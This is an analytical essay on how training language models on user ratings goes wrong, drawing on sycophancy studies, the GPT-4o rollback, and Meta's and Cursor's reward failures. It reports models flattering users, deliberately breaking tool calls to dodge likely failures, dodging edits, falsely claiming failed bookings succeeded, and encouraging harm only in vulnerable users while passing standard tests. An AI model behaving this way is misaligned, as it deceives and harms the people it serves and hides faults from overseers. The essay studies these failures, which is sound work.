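so the model becomes slightly more flattering. A perfect aggregator would deliver exactly this update. If 100 of the 100,000 users were hostile, finding and removing them all would change the average by only about 0.0005. Clipping at 0.5 wouldn't change it at all. The median is 0, because 27% of the updates are +0.5, 25% are −0.5 and the rest are zero. But the median would also be 0 if users preferred frank answers by the same margin, so it prevents the bad habit only by preventing the good one too.

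A small preference can also have a large effect over time. The average update is 0.04 · q(1 − q), which stays positive until *q* reaches 1. After enough rounds, a four-point difference in approval produces a model that flatters everyone, including people who would rather hear the truth. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model would stop this drift partway.

### How strongly honest people favor agreement

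Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

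The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a conflict and saw either a sycophantic reply, which took the person's side, or one that didn't. In the second, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a model set up to reply in one of these two ways. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they were right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% and 10%. The researchers recorded what people said they intended to do and didn't follow up on what they did. But a provider training on the quality ratings would have moved its model toward the replies that made people's judgment worse.

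The preference isn't uniform, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three collections of human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. For each collection, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
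|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked for the more helpful response | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors voting for whichever answer they liked | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries, in a study of values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The two responses were often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. That seems right, but their results are less reassuring for live training. Chatbot Arena is the dataset closest to ordinary users rating a product, and its voters favored agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong. The average of honest feedback therefore depends partly on whom the provider asks and how.

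People mistakenly reward other behavior besides flattery. In public chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew the update was a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

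OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

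A small change in weights can reverse the direction of training. In an invented example, the main signal scores frank answers 0.02 higher than flattering ones, and the ratings signal scores flattering answers 0.08 higher. If ratings have 10% of the weight, flattery has a net disadvantage of 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.01. If ratings have 30%, flattery has a net advantage of 0.01. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

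The tests before launch failed for different reasons:

- The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These tests look at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to please users should do well on them.
- Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

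For a provider that trains on live use, the most important failure was in the A/B tests. They independently checked whether the update worked as intended, but not whether users' approval was the right goal. Cursor's A/B tests of Composer have a similar limit, since they measure whether users keep edits and complain less.

No aggregation rule would have helped, because the harm didn't require any hostile ratings. Faster releases would have made it worse. A provider that released a new checkpoint every five hours would have trained about a dozen more on users' reactions between the end of the rollout and Sunday night.

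### Signals that fail when a model trains on them

Meta had a similar experience with its social chat model. Two of its user-signal models, which predicted whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, agreed well with its main reward model in a small study. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the final answer. The reward model therefore favored long answers over questions.
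- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night". The reward model learned to favor flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model could score well by recognizing the use instead of judging the response.
- The reward model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

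These patterns all appear across ordinary users' honest ratings, so an aggregation rule that stays close to the honest average will preserve them.

Careful annotation doesn't fully prevent the problem. Meta's main reward came from paid annotators, and version 12 of its model still over-optimized it. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, this win rate was 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

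Cursor's failures came from gaps in its reward. It originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so broken calls never earned a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Under the toy version of Tab's rewards, 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure, a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so not attempting it scores higher. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

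In the second, subtler failure, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates would have fallen steeply if they hadn't changed the reward. Meta's signals instead discouraged clarifying questions. In both cases, the users could have been sincere, and the error was in how the provider turned their behavior into a number.

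### Harm confined to a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings can harm a small group while leaving everyone else's experience unchanged. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each cycle, the model talked to these simulated users and was then trained on their positive and negative ratings with KTO, the method Hillel and colleagues used in their ratings-only attack.

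When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

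The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by limiting such feedback to 2% of users. Background text about each user hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that is triggered by signs of a vulnerable user and can form without an attacker.

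The running example shows why averages hide this kind of harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 users are vulnerable in this way and the subject comes up for one in 20 of them each round. That makes 100 harmful conversations a round, or one in 1,000. If the harmful answers raise approval in those conversations from 50% to 90%, overall approval, the provider's main metric, rises by 0.04 percentage points. A reviewer who reads 200 random conversations has an 82% chance of finding none of the harmful ones.

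The defenses do no better. There are as many of these people as hostile accounts in the running example, 100, but they are different people each round. Any one of them appears only about seven times in a month, so a history of each account would show little that was unusual. Clipping doesn't change their updates, which are of ordinary length. A median would probably block them, but it would also block the 250 people who report a wrong dosage. Comparing results for different groups of users would reveal the harm if the provider knew which groups to separate.

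The two obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

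These were small models from 2024, and all the users were simulated. Later work covers real people and newer models, but only parts of the process. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later expressed regret.

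Newer models also respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A model that remembers past conversations may therefore already have the cues it would need to treat vulnerable people differently. Neither study shows that training on real users' ratings has taught a deployed model to do this.

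### How a model shapes its own raters

In the federated learning experiments described earlier, the model does not change the honest data. A photograph of a car is still a photograph of a car after the model mislabels it. Keyboard prediction is a partial exception, because the suggestions can influence what people type. In live training, the honest average depends on the model, because each version produces the conversations that users rate and can change what users think. This can happen in at least three ways.

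The model can change people's opinions. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation with a model that agreed with them made people surer of themselves and more trusting of the model. If that trust raises their later ratings, flattery earns more reward the longer it continues. Williams and colleagues argue that any system trained to maximize a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward, and that stronger training methods would make this influence more effective.

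Flattery can also change who gives the ratings. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like flattery and 400 dislike it. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each month, about 471 and 113 remain after a year. The share who like flattery has risen from 60% to 81% without anyone changing their mind. A provider that looked only at current users would see growing demand for flattery, even though flattery had driven other users away.

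Finally, the model's past responses become part of its next training prompts. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from their reward model's input, so it couldn't reward them. The chat model still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per response to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversations. If the provider collects new conversations from this model, the next version trains on prompts with even more emojis.

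This feedback loop makes current users less reliable judges of whether the model is improving, since their standards may have shifted with it. Comparing the model with an old version on fixed prompts avoids the problem, as long as the model hasn't already influenced the judges.

### Whether real users expose the problem

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that anything is wrong. Real users are trying to get work done and will object when the model fails them, so each exploit serves as a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

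The cases support part of this argument:

| Case | What the reward or the users favored | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's clarifying questions | Avoiding risky edits | Cursor's monitoring of editing rates |
| GPT-4o | Flattery | Two days of use after the full release |
| Meta's version 12 | Responses that the reward model overrated | An A/B test of engagement |
| Simulated booking assistant | Claiming that a failed booking had worked | A separate model that judged the conversations |
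| Claude conversations with potential for harm | Validation and ready-made decisions | Researchers' automated analysis of the logs |

Real use quickly revealed the problems with GPT-4o and Meta's version 12. But GPT-4o's early users had liked the update in the A/B tests, so their feedback didn't expose the fault. Cursor found that Composer was avoiding edits because Cursor was tracking a number that wasn't part of Composer's reward. In the last two cases, the users were satisfied when they gave their ratings.

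Cursor's argument works best when users can see a failure before their feedback reaches the training loop. Programmers will usually notice code that doesn't run, but they may not notice a missing security check. An insecure edit can stay in the codebase for months, and Cursor's measure of persistent edits would count it as a success. Hillel and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code of this kind. The consequences of advice about a marriage or an illness may take years to appear, and the user may never connect them with the model.

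Cursor's argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, which is the part most in doubt. People can want both approval now and a good decision later, and a rating given within an hour mostly measures whether they got approval.

Waiting for later feedback should help with some of this. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Jackson and colleagues expect that as Composer takes on longer tasks, users will judge finished work instead of single edits, which would produce fewer but clearer signals. Later feedback could include the regret that Sharma and colleagues found. It wouldn't capture harm to people who remain convinced the model was right or who have stopped using it.

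Replacing users with an automated judge also has risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a catalog of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasis agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The increase is modest, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it, but a provider might reasonably ask a judge to reward any of the 20.
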